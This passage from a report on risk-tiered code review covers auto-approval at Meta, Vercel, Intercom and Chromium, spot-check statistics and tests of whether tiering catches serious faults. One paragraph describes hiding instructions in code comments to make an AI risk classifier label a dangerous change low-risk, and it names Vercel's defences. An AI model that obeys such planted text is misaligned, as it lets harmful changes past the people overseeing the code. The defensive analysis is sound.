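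Meta's researchers acknowledge much of this. They did not assign changes to RADAR at random, and they write that the safety comparison is not a causal estimate. The rules and models changed during the rollout. Engineers may fix a fault without recording an incident, revert a harmless change as a precaution, or blame the wrong change when several merge close together. The researchers also warn that the results may not apply to companies with weaker tests or less gradual releases, and they leave the rate of escapes to future work.

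### A comparison inside the low tier

Comparing changes within the same tier removes some of the selection bias. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes an attempt at such a comparison. Vercel, which hosts websites and sells AI tools to developers, had found that reviewers approved over half of the changes in one large codebase without a comment. It had a language model label each change high or low risk, and let the low-risk ones merge without human review.

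Engineers reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and two of the 513 that people still reviewed. This comparison is better than Meta's because all 1,184 changes had the same label. But authors chose which changes to have reviewed, and they may have chosen the ones they were unsure about. There were also only two reverts, and both would fall in the reviewed group about 19% of the time even if review made no difference. And a revert is only a rough sign of a serious fault.

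The low-risk label is less reliable than these figures suggest. Vercel reports that its model marks 92% of security changes and 93% of data-integrity changes as high risk, so it labels the other 8% and 7% low risk. The model defaults to low when it finds no evidence of risk, which is the opposite of the default in the safety standards for cars and medical devices. Whatever the model decides, Vercel requires human review of any change that touches a file with a designated owner or that touches 100 or more files.

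Somebody could also write a change to deceive the model, for example by hiding instructions in a code comment. Vercel strips out invisible characters, never automatically approves changes from first-time contributors, and tests three such attacks each time it updates the system. It argues that the worst result of a successful attack is that one low-risk change merges. But an attacker would try to get a dangerous change labelled low-risk, and only the ownership rules and the file limit could then stop it.

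Vercel's most encouraging results were for high-risk changes, where tiering is meant to improve review. The wait for a first review of large high-risk changes fell from 24.7 hours to 9.0, and the share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. Reviewers had fewer changes to read, but they also saw a new warning on each high-risk change. The warning may explain part of the improvement, since a one-sentence instruction alone had a large effect in the experiment by Braz and colleagues. The share of quick, careless approvals barely changed, from 12.4% to 11.9%. In the one rollback linked to an incident, the model had marked the change high-risk and a human reviewer had approved it.

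Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that AI now approves 19% of code changes at the customer-service software company without a human reviewer. Engineers reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to its server code and 5.39% of human-written ones. These rates compare who wrote the code rather than how it was reviewed, and agents may get the easier work. Intercom gives a more informative example, in which its reviewing agent flagged a one-line wording change as wrong. The engineers assumed the agent was mistaken, but the new text contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code. A person glancing at the change would almost certainly have missed the contradiction.

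Both companies say automatic approval is compatible with SOC 2, a standard under which auditors examine a company's internal controls. Vercel argues that such frameworks require a consistent, documented process for changes, but not necessarily manual review. Intercom involved its auditors before expanding the system, which is safer than involving them afterward.

### Changes that a rule can prove harmless

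Since March 2021, Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, has required a second person to review every change and an owner of the files to approve it, according to the project's *Mandatory Code-Review and Native OWNERS*. A bot called Rubber Stamper can take the place of the second person if a program can prove that the change is benign.

Google's *Rubber-Stamper* (2025) describes a bot that can approve changes to harmless files, such as translations or files in folders that contain no code. It can also approve reverts and exact copies of a merged change onto another branch. A revert must only undo the earlier change and, by default, must come within seven days. Teams can list files that always need a human reviewer. If the author uploads a new version, the bot has to check it again.

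Rubber Stamper never gives the owner's approval, because then anyone able to create a revert could quietly undo a security patch without involving anyone else. Chromium's engineers seem to have learned this during development, because Chromium's *[rubber-stamper] Remove Owners-Override label due to security hole* (2020) records that they removed the bot's power to override owners three months before the policy began. Edits to the bot's own rules go to a security team.

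These rules need no estimate of risk and no model that an attacker could manipulate. But they cover far fewer changes than RADAR does, and someone still has to decide which files are harmless. Chromium's list includes the files that record expected test results, although a wrong edit there could hide a failing test. Chromium still requires human review of documentation because its senior leaders concluded that review improved it enough to justify the delay.

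A smaller company can copy most of this in a day or two. The online shop's check for edits that change only comments is similar.

### Approving a transformation once

Some edits are too numerous to review one at a time but follow a single rule, such as renaming a function wherever it appears. Google's *Large-Scale Changes* explains how the company handles them. An engineer writes a short proposal, and a committee of about a dozen people discusses it. A tool named Rosie then splits the work into thousands of small changes and tests each one.

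Google used to send large-scale automated changes to the owners of each folder but found that they often gave them only a cursory look, because they trusted the engineers behind the work. It now usually assigns all of the changes to one "global approver" who understands the transformation. The approver uses tools to approve every change that fits the expected pattern and reads only the exceptions. At Meta, changes from an approved transformation program skip both the risk score and the language model. Chromium's *Chrome Large Scale Changes* describes a more cautious process, in which a second person spot-checks the changes before approving them all at once.

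This works because the transformation is deterministic, so an approver who understands the rule knows a great deal about edits they have not read. A language model told to make the same edit in 300 files may not make it the same way in every file.

The team can still use an agent to write the transformation program, as long as the agent doesn't make the edits itself. Suppose the team wants each call to the bookkeeping service's date function to include the customer's time zone. The agent writes a script, and a developer reads the script and a few dozen of its edits. The release system then reruns the script on the old code to confirm that the result matches the submitted changes exactly. Any edit that differs goes through ordinary review.

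A correct script can still break unusual code. For example, a change that requires a time zone might crash a nightly report that runs for all customers at once, because the report has no single time zone to supply. Google's committee has rejected some transformations as too dangerous, including one that would have replaced an old notation for null pointers in C++ with the modern one.

### Reviewing after the merge

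In deferred review, developers merge a change without waiting for approval, and someone reviews it afterwards. The Apache open-source project worked this way in its early years. Most projects have since abandoned the practice, according to *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023), which asks developers whether they would accept its return. The question responds to a common complaint, especially on teams of senior engineers, about waiting hours or days for approval of a one-line formatting fix.

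A fault can do damage between the merge and the review. If a team reviews its deferred changes every Friday, a fault merged on Monday stays in the live system for four days. That hardly matters for a clumsy sentence on a help page, but it would be unacceptable for anything that could expose private data. Deferred review therefore suits changes whose harm is reversible, which is nearly the same condition that put them in a low tier.

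Deferred reviews are also easy to postpone because nobody is waiting for them. The shop could stop automatic merging when the backlog of unread changes reaches a limit, perhaps 50.

Older evidence seems to count against merging without review. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* cites a study by Bavota and Russo in which unreviewed changes were more than twice as likely to introduce bugs as reviewed ones. In Meta's comparison, the difference was a factor of 50 in the other direction. Neither result isolates the effect of reading the code, because the reason a change skipped review may also affect its risk. At Meta, a change skipped review because several filters had classified it as safe, while elsewhere it may skip review because the author was in a hurry.

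### What a team loses when nobody reads

Some of the losses from reducing human review are unrelated to faults. Agarwal and colleagues, who analysed 3,100 articles and online discussions about code review, emphasise "comprehension debt", the growing gap between the code a team owns and the code its members understand. Their sources are practitioners' opinions, which show that people worry about this debt but don't measure it. The harm would come later, when the on-call engineer has to repair code that no colleague has ever read.

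Meta's researchers analysed who learns about whose code through review. They concluded that reducing human review is currently a favourable trade-off because RADAR's changes differ from the ones people usually review, but that this may change as RADAR covers more. Engineers don't need to learn much from the deletion of an unused function, but they would have more to learn from a hundred small features.

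Reviewers who see every change also notice when changes that seem safe separately are risky together. An agent might add a function that exports a customer's expenses in one change and a page of public download links in the next. Each could pass an automatic check that looks at one change at a time. Intercom's agent does not approve large changes, which makes each approved change easier to revert but also encourages authors to split their work into pieces like these.

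The team also loses information about the agent. *Before AI Ships Code, Show Me the Receipts* (2026) describes how PagerDuty, which makes incident-alert software, plans to decide which changes can merge without human review. The company sorts changes into 50 groups, based on ten kinds of work and five levels of impact, and records how often people approve an agent's change in each group without asking for revisions. Once a group's changes merge automatically, people no longer approve them, so the company would stop collecting the evidence it used to justify that decision.

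PagerDuty admits that approvals were never very good evidence, because an excellent change and one that nobody read carefully both count as approved. The company plans to have people review a sample of automatically merged changes, and suggests occasionally returning a whole group to full review. As of July 2026, the system was only collecting data and not yet merging changes.

### What spot checks can prove

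The 3 ÷ n rule that applies to a runbook's record also shows how much a clean sample can prove. Let p be the share of low-tier changes with a serious fault. The chance that n randomly chosen changes contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest plausible rate at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If the true rate were higher than 3 ÷ n, more than 95% of samples of size n would contain at least one fault.

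| Changes read, all without a serious fault | Highest plausible fault rate | Reading time at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 | 5 hours |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 500 hours |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 hours |

For Vercel's 671 changes without a revert, the formula gives a highest plausible revert rate of about 0.45%. Vercel reports 0.6%, using a slightly more cautious formula. Both limits are above the 0.39% of reviewed changes that engineers reverted, so the data can't rule out that skipping review made reverts somewhat more common.

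To show that serious faults occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 changes, a team would have to read 30,000 changes and find no serious faults. That is nearly three years of work for one person. A company with 3,000 low-tier changes a year would need ten years to produce that many. By then its agents would have changed several times, and clean samples from an old agent are weak evidence about a new one.

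The table is also optimistic because it assumes the reader finds every fault. In the earlier model of review, an hour of reading finds 63% of serious faults, but ten minutes finds only about 15%. At that detection rate, the team would need nearly 200,000 clean samples to support the same claim. Spending longer on each sample would reduce the number of samples needed but not the total hours, at least in that model.

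Spot checks cannot establish that a low-risk tier is free of rare, serious faults, but they can reveal common problems quickly. If one change in 20 has a fault that reviewers recognise, a sample of 60 will almost certainly include at least one faulty change.

They can also show whether changes are in the right tier, which takes far fewer samples. A serious fault in the low tier will usually be in a change that should not have been there, such as an edit to a permission check that the classifier took for restructuring. For that route, the rate is a product:

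serious faults = share of changes in too low a tier × share of those with a serious fault

If at most 1 in 100 low-tier changes belongs in a higher tier, and 1 in 100 of those has a serious fault, then at most 1 in 10,000 low-tier changes is both misclassified and seriously faulty. By the formula, 300 sampled changes with no tier errors are enough to support the misclassification figure. Checking a change's tier might take a minute, so the work would take about five hours instead of 5,000. At the twenty changes a week suggested for the online shop, it would be finished in 15 weeks.

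The saving depends on the second figure, which the audit doesn't test. If 1 in 10 of the misplaced changes had a serious fault, the result would be 1 in 1,000. The team can estimate the second figure from the faults that reviewers find in the high tier, where people read every change. The audit also doesn't cover serious faults in changes that belong in the low tier, so that tier still depends on limits to what its changes can reach.

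A random sample can easily miss a small group of misplaced changes. Suppose a company's classifier, like Vercel's, puts 8% of security changes in the low tier. If the company has 50 security changes, four of them land in that tier, which holds 600 changes in all. An auditor who checks 50 random changes from the tier has about a 70% chance of seeing none of the four. Searching the tier for words such as "permission", "token" and "password" and reading every match would probably find them sooner. The team needs both methods because a search finds only the dangers somebody thought to list, and estimating how many changes are misplaced across the whole tier requires a random sample.

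## Measuring whether the scheme catches serious failures

Auditing the low tier finds changes that belong in a higher one, but a team also needs to know whether tiering stops more serious faults than reviewing every change equally did. The yearly count of serious incidents is a poor measure of this because it is so small. A company that expects eight a year will have five or fewer about one year in five by chance.

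Tiering can fail in three ways. It may put dangerous changes in a low tier, reviewers in the high tier may miss the faults, or the same people might have found more faults without any tiers. At CrowdStrike the sorting failed, and with Cloudflare's OAuth library the review did. The measures are:

sorting rate = serious faults in the high tier ÷ all serious faults

detection rate = serious faults found by high-tier reviewers ÷ serious faults in the high tier

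gain from tiering = share of serious faults caught with tiers − share caught without tiers in the same reviewer hours

A team can estimate the first two from its own records. The third compares what happened with what would have happened if the team had acted differently, so estimating it requires an experiment.

### Tier assigned and tier deserved

Suppose the online shop traces 50 incidents from the last three years to the changes that caused them. For each change, it looks up the tier at the time of merging, then works out what the tier should have been, based on the harm the fault did or could easily have done. An hour without a working checkout means tier 3, and a stranger reading customers' accounts means tier 4.

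| Tier assigned | Deserved tier 4 | Deserved tier 3 | Deserved tier 2 | Deserved tier 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| 3 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 1 | 19 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 15 | 14 | 17 | 4 | 50 |

The changes behind fifteen incidents deserved tier 4, and nine of them were in it, so the sorting rate appears to be 60%. But this leaves out the faults that reviewers caught before release, most of which were probably in tier 4. Suppose the review records show 21 serious faults caught in tier 4 and four in lower tiers. The shop then had 40 serious faults, 30 of them in tier 4, so the sorting rate was 75%. The detection rate in tier 4 was 21 of 30, or 70%. Reviewers caught 25 of the 40 overall, so tiering helped only if reviewing all changes equally in the same hours would have caught fewer than 25.

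Counting only incidents can badly mislead a team whose reviewers are good. If the reviewers had found 29 of the 30 faults in tier 4, only one of the seven remaining serious incidents would have come from that tier. That 14% share would make the sorting look terrible, although the sorting had not changed.

The six misplaced changes and the nine missed ones need different remedies. For each misplaced change, the shop can ask whether a rule written beforehand could have moved it to a higher tier without also moving up hundreds of harmless changes. For each missed change, it can ask whether a better-chosen reviewer or more time would have helped, or whether only a boundary or a slower release would have.

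With so few incidents, reading each one is more useful than calculating percentages. Nine out of 15 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a third to over four-fifths. Whoever grades the incidents knows how each one ended, so it helps to have two people grade them separately by written rules. The last few months will look better than they should, because some faults from that period have not yet caused incidents.

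If two reviewers independently read every tier 4 change, the shop can estimate how many faults both missed. If one reviewer finds *a* faults, the other finds *b*, and they have *m* in common, the estimated total is *a* × *b* ÷ *m*. Suppose they found 16 and 15 serious faults, ten of them in common, which gives the 21 distinct faults above. The estimated total is 16 × 15 ÷ 10 = 24, so they seem to have missed three. But nine faults that both missed had already caused incidents. The formula assumes that every fault is equally easy to find, but some, such as a missing permission check, are hard for both reviewers to find, so the estimate is best treated as a minimum.

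### How concentrated serious faults are

Sorting code by risk can work only if serious faults cluster in places people can identify in advance. *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* (Theisen, Herzig and colleagues, 2015) looked for such places in Windows 8. When a program crashes, the system can record a stack trace, a list of the functions that were running at the time. If a user's activity led to the crash, users can reach that code, and an attacker may reach it too. The researchers collected the binaries (compiled program files) that appeared in such traces and counted the known vulnerabilities in them.

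Files from crashes made up 48.4% of the binaries and contained 94.6% of the vulnerabilities. Files from crashes in the kernel, the privileged core of Windows, made up only 7.1% of the binaries but contained 40.6% of the vulnerabilities. At least one of the percentages is slightly off, since files from ordinary programs' crashes made up 40.2%, and 40.2% and 7.1% add up to 47.3%, not 48.4%. The link between crashes and vulnerabilities may exist partly because people looked harder for vulnerabilities in code that crashes, and because large binaries have more room for both.

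The broadest figures for live services come from *Implementing technology change*, a review by Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). It covers more than a million changes that 23 banks, insurers and other financial firms made in 2019. The firms labelled nearly 68,000 of them "major", which usually meant extra scrutiny and approval by a board. Major changes caused an incident 3.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for changes of all types, but they caused only 2,600 incidents. The review gives the total number of incidents as 13,767 in one place and nearly 20,000 in another, so 81% to 87% came from outside the firms' top tier.

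The table compares these results with the best figure from Meta's 2023 backtest. The ratio is a group's share of faults divided by its share of code or changes, so a group picked at random would have a ratio of 1.

| High-risk group | Share of code or changes | Share of vulnerabilities or incidents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 8 binaries in kernel crashes | 7.1% | 40.6% | 5.7 |
| Windows 8 binaries in kernel or ordinary crashes | 48.4% | 94.6% | 2.0 |
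| Major changes at the 23 financial firms | about 7% | 13–19% | 2–3 |
| Riskiest 5% of changes at Meta | 5% | 26.2% | 5.2 |

The rows measure different things, so small differences between them mean little. Faults do cluster, but no small group contained nearly all of them in any of these cases. It took half the binaries to cover nearly all the Windows vulnerabilities. A top tier of 5% or 10% will therefore probably not contain almost every fault.

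There are two reasons to be more optimistic about serious faults. First, extra scrutiny may have prevented some incidents from major changes, which would make the label look worse than it was. Second, most of the firms' incidents were minor, with only 14% affecting customers, and the gravest faults may be more concentrated than the rest. For example, a fault that lets strangers read accounts has to be in code that can reach accounts. The FCA's text doesn't give the number of high-severity incidents that came from major changes, the figure a tiering team would most like to have.

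Theisen and colleagues also trained a model to predict which code was vulnerable, using 29 measures such as size, complexity and recent edits. Across all of Windows, about half of the binaries it flagged were vulnerable, but it found only 7% of the vulnerable binaries and 2% of the vulnerable source files. When they restricted the model to code seen in crashes, those figures rose to 10% and 5%. Later models also did poorly on realistic Linux data. Checking whether an outsider can reach the code finds nearly all the vulnerable code, though it flags far too much. The model flags little code but misses nearly all that is vulnerable. Missing vulnerable code is the worse error when deciding what may skip close review, so reachability is the better basis for a tier. A model can then help reviewers decide what to read first within that tier.

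Outages also have causes other than program code. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* classifies the triggers in a sample of thousands of the company's outage reports from 2010 to 2017. New program versions triggered 37% of the outages, configuration changes 31%, changes in user behaviour 9% and data-processing pipelines 6%. The rest came from suppliers, hardware, slow declines in performance and capacity shortages.

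So a scheme that sorted only program code could have affected at most 37% of those triggers. Including configuration raises the maximum to 68%. These figures are old, but configuration or data also triggered the failures at CrowdStrike, Google Cloud and Cloudflare. When a new setting exposes an old bug in the code, as happened in those failures, the organization should record the tiers of both changes.

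### Where vulnerabilities in AI-written code turn up

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* tracks publicly disclosed vulnerabilities that AI-written code introduced. From May 2025 to 24 March 2026, it found 78 and rated 43 of them high or critical. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports six in January 2026, 15 in February and at least 35 in March.

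Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar* explains that the tracker starts from the change that fixed a vulnerability and works back to the change that introduced the faulty lines. It then looks for signs of an AI tool, such as a line naming the tool as co-author, and a language model checks whether that change caused the flaw. The tracker misses tools that leave no such sign and any flaw without a public fix, which rules out about three-quarters of the 46,831 advisories it scanned. The count is therefore probably far too low, and part of the rise could come from more tools leaving such signs.

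The ten most recent cases on the site give some idea of where the flaws were. Three were in login or permission checks, including a chat plugin that let everybody in when its list of permitted users was empty. A fourth was a setting that trusted requests from any website, and a fifth was a weakness in a cryptography library. A tier table would probably have put all five in the top tier. The other five were in less obvious places, including a settings menu that let ordinary users steal every password and key the program held, a function that downloads media files, and a function that follows links from web searches. A list of sensitive folders could easily leave these in a middle tier. Ten cases are very few, though, and half of them come from one program, the AI agent OpenClaw.

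*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) reports 1,186 vulnerabilities in deployed applications that people had built mainly by instructing an AI. It rates 65.77% of them as critical or high severity, and they were concentrated in access control, login and injection. AI agents audited the applications, so the mix may partly reflect what those agents are good at finding.

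*AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects from 2022 to 2025. It suggests that AI was used mostly for tests, documentation, restructuring and code that connects other parts, while people still wrote most of the core logic and security settings. If that still holds, most AI-written changes in established projects fall into the lower tiers. But the finding depends on a program that guesses whether a person or an AI wrote each piece of code. The program learned from human code written between 2008 and 2010 and AI code from recent models, so it may partly have learned to tell old code from new. Coding agents have also become much more capable since the study period.

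Wang and colleagues also report that defects introduced by AI lasted longer and spread to more files where review was shallow. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, found a way this could happen. They removed code at the site of a known memory flaw in real C and C++ projects and asked an agent to rewrite it. The agent got the same task in two versions of the project. Similar code elsewhere in the project was safe in one version and lacked a protection, such as an input length check, in the other.

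When the unsafe example was present, agents including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra produced secure solutions 35.4 percentage points less often on average. In a second experiment, agents wrote new web applications beside unrelated existing ones, and the effect was only 3.4 points. Warning the agents to be careful reduced the copying but didn't stop it. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review their own flawed code, the agents recognised the flaw 69.9% of the time.

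This matters for the sorting rate because a flaw can spread beyond the tier where it started. An unsafe file download in a low-tier report page may become the model for one in the expenses service. When the bookkeeping service finds a serious flaw in low-tier code, it should search the whole codebase for copies and count each copy it finds in tier 4.

### What approval boards achieved

Many organisations already have their riskiest changes reviewed by a change advisory board, a group of managers and specialists outside the team that wrote the change. The best-known evidence on these boards comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a Google research programme that surveys people who work in software. *Streamlining change approval*, which summarises DORA's 2019 findings, reports that outside approval was associated with slower delivery. DORA found no evidence that more formal outside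 review was associated with a lower change fail rate, the share of releases that cause a failure.

Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim reached much the same result in an earlier analysis of surveys from 2014 to 2017, according to Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*. A separate survey by the research firm Forrester, reported in *The New Change Management*, partly supports this result. It found no correlation between sending every change to a board and better availability or fewer failed changes, but a strong correlation between effective change management in general and availability.

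In these surveys, people report how their organisation approves changes and how often its changes fail, and researchers look for a correlation across organisations. This can show that boards are slow, because the delay is large and noticeable, but it is much weaker evidence that boards prevent no failures. Suppose boards cut the share of releases that fail from 20% to 15% at organisations with fragile systems. If organisations with sturdier systems and no board also have a 15% failure rate, the survey will show no correlation, even though the boards prevented a quarter of their organisations' failures. Well-run organisations may also be the first to abolish their boards, which would bias the comparison too.

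A slow page and a data leak also count equally toward the fail rate. If one failure in 100 is serious, a board that stopped half of the serious ones would lower a 15% fail rate to 14.925%, a change no survey could detect. The DORA findings are therefore good evidence against sending ordinary changes to a board, but they provide little evidence on whether close scrutiny prevents rare disasters.

An expert in the top tier reads the code itself while the author can still easily alter it, whereas a board usually judges a description of the change some time after the author has finished it. DORA objects to boards because people so far from a change may not understand its implications. It recommends peer review for every change and additional scrutiny for those that analysis flags as high-risk, which is close to tiering. It also lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake.

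The FCA's figures support the doubts about boards. Boards approved over 90% of the major changes they considered, and at some firms they rejected none in 2019. A high approval rate is limited evidence, because authors may fix problems before the meeting or withdraw weak proposals. But firms in the FCA's workshops also said that board members needed to be chosen carefully and that subject specialists should check the changes.

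DORA argues that slow approval leads people to save up work and release it in larger batches, which then fail more often, and says its data support this. A team whose expert-only top tier has a three-week queue could see the same effect. It should therefore track the size of tier 4 changes along with the wait, and treat a rise in both as a sign that the queue is creating risk.

### Tests that would show whether tiering helps

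No organisation seems to have published a comparison of tiered and equal review using the same reviewer hours. Meta's incident rates for automatically approved changes can't provide this comparison, because Meta chose those changes for looking safe. Its trial on risky changes did not measure incidents. Three tests would each partly show whether tiered review catches serious failures.

The easiest method is to replay past faults through the current rules and see which tier each would now get. This measures only the sorting. To estimate a sorting rate of about 75% to within ten percentage points, the shop needs around 72 serious faults. It finds 40 every three years, including those caught in review, so collecting enough would take more than five years. The shop should leave out any fault that led to one of the current rules, because that rule will catch it by design. It should also replay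 about 1,000 ordinary changes, since a rule that sent everything to tier 4 would have a perfect sorting rate.

The second test sends a random share of low-tier changes to full review before they merge and lets the rest through as usual, then compares the incidents. The number needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 95% confidence, is approximately

n = 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

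where p₁ and p₂ are the two incident rates. If full review would halve the rate, this becomes about 47 ÷ p₁. The first row of the table uses the rate for changes not labelled major at the FCA's firms, and the last column assumes 35,000 low-tier changes a year, which is how many changes of all kinds the average firm made.

| Incident rate without full review | Changes needed in each group | Time to collect both groups |
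|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 3,300 | 10 weeks |
| 0.1% | 47,000 | 2 years 8 months |
| 0.01% | 470,000 | 27 years |

A large firm could therefore learn quickly whether light review lets through more everyday incidents, but it could never learn this way about serious faults that occur once in 10,000 changes. It can reduce the number of full reviews by making the groups unequal. At an incident rate of 1.4%, comparing 1,400 fully reviewed changes with about 12,300 lightly reviewed ones works as well as comparing two groups of 3,300.

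This test also can't show whether tiering helps overall, because it measures only the faults missed in the low tier for lack of review. If all changes had been reviewed equally, the hours spent reading low-tier changes would have come out of tier 4, and the test doesn't measure how many faults the organisation would then have missed there.

Serious faults are rare, so a team can measure detection by planting known ones. A security engineer rebuilds past faults in realistic new changes and submits these like any others. The team reviews by tier in a randomly chosen half of the weeks and divides the same hours equally across changes in the other half. If equal review finds 50% of the planted faults and tiered review finds 70%, about 90 faults under each arrangement are enough to detect the difference. If the rates are 60% and 70%, it takes about 350 under each. To estimate only the detection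 rate, without comparing arrangements, 81 faults would be enough to get within ten percentage points.

The result depends on where the engineer plants the faults, because tiering will perform much better than the alternative if they are all in the login code and worse if they are all in help pages. The engineer should spread them across the tiers in the same proportions as real serious faults, which at the shop means putting three-quarters in tier 4. The engineer should also choose each fault's location based on the harm it would do there and let the ordinary rules assign the tier, so that the test includes mistakes in sorting.

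Planting faults also has drawbacks. The bookkeeping service reviews about 400 tier 4 changes a year, so 90 planted faults would make up nearly a fifth of the total, and reviewers would soon expect them and look harder than usual. A small company would do better to plant one or two a month and wait longer for results. A lock hidden from reviewers has to stop every planted fault from merging. Reviewers should know that the test exists, but not which changes are part of it. In 2021, the Linux kernel's maintainers banned contributions from the University of Minnesota after researchers there had submitted deliberately flawed changes without telling the maintainers.

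### How a scheme decays

Human or AI authors who know the rules can work around them, and a scheme can also get worse when no one is trying to evade it.

The top tier tends to grow because teams naturally respond to an incident by adding a rule that sends more changes to tier 4. DORA counts adding process after failures among the common mistakes. The four experts at the bookkeeping service together have 25.6 hours a week for tier 4. With eight changes a week, each change gets 3.2 person-hours. If new rules raise the number to sixteen, each gets 1.6, so the login change is still in the top tier but gets half the reading time. The team can detect this drop by tracking person-hours per tier 4 change, but not by tracking the share of changes that had "expert review". Dropping triggers that never lead to a finding slows the tier's growth, but the team should keep any that guard against a disaster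 too rare to have shown up.

Authors may also split or trim changes to stay below a limit. If changes of 400 lines or more go up a tier, the team can count the changes just above and below that number. Sixty changes a month with 350 to 399 lines and only twelve with 400 to 449 would suggest that people are trying to stay under the limit. Some of this is welcome, because smaller changes are easier to review. Splitting is a concern when the pieces of one task would have been in a higher tier together. To find these cases, a script can recombine each task's changes every month and run the tier rules on the result.

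A list of sensitive areas goes out of date as the software changes. Theisen and Williams, in *Advanced Metrics for Risk-Based Attack Surface Approximation*, used about nine million crash reports each from Windows 8 and 8.1 and found that the code outsiders could reach changed over time. A new setting can expose old code that nobody has edited. Every quarter, the bookkeeping service could compare its list with the files that appear in recent crash reports, those that hold a database password, and those that accept requests from the internet. If the list omits any of these files, someone needs to decide whether to add them. A pattern on the list that no longer matches any file is also a warning, because somebody may have moved the login code to a path its owner isn't assigned to.

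Reviewers can start approving changes without reading them while every record still looks correct. An expert who approves a 300-line permission change in four minutes has probably not read it. Review times are easy to collect, but a long one may only mean that the reviewer left the page open, so planted faults are a better check. Another check is to run an automatic scanner on accepted and rejected changes and compare the results. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) did this for 675 changes by AI tools. Among those by the coding tool Cursor, the scanner found problems in 11.1% of accepted changes, 20.0% of rejected ones and 41.7% of those still open. The groups are small, with only twelve open changes, but reviewers who had stopped reading would be unlikely to produce such a gap. If a team's accepted changes had as many problems as its rejected ones, it would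 have reason to check whether reviewers were reading them.

The emergency route is the last thing to watch, because it lets a change skip part of the normal checks. Across the firms the FCA studied, 3% to 5% of changes were labelled emergencies, but at some firms the share was almost 20%. Only 1.5% of emergency changes caused a new incident, a slightly lower rate than for other changes, although the FCA notes that faults in them may have been recorded under an incident that was already open. The FCA also found that firms with more outdated technology tended to use the label more. A high share may therefore mean that systems keep breaking, or that people are using the label to avoid the queue. Reading a dozen of last month's emergency changes should be enough to tell which.
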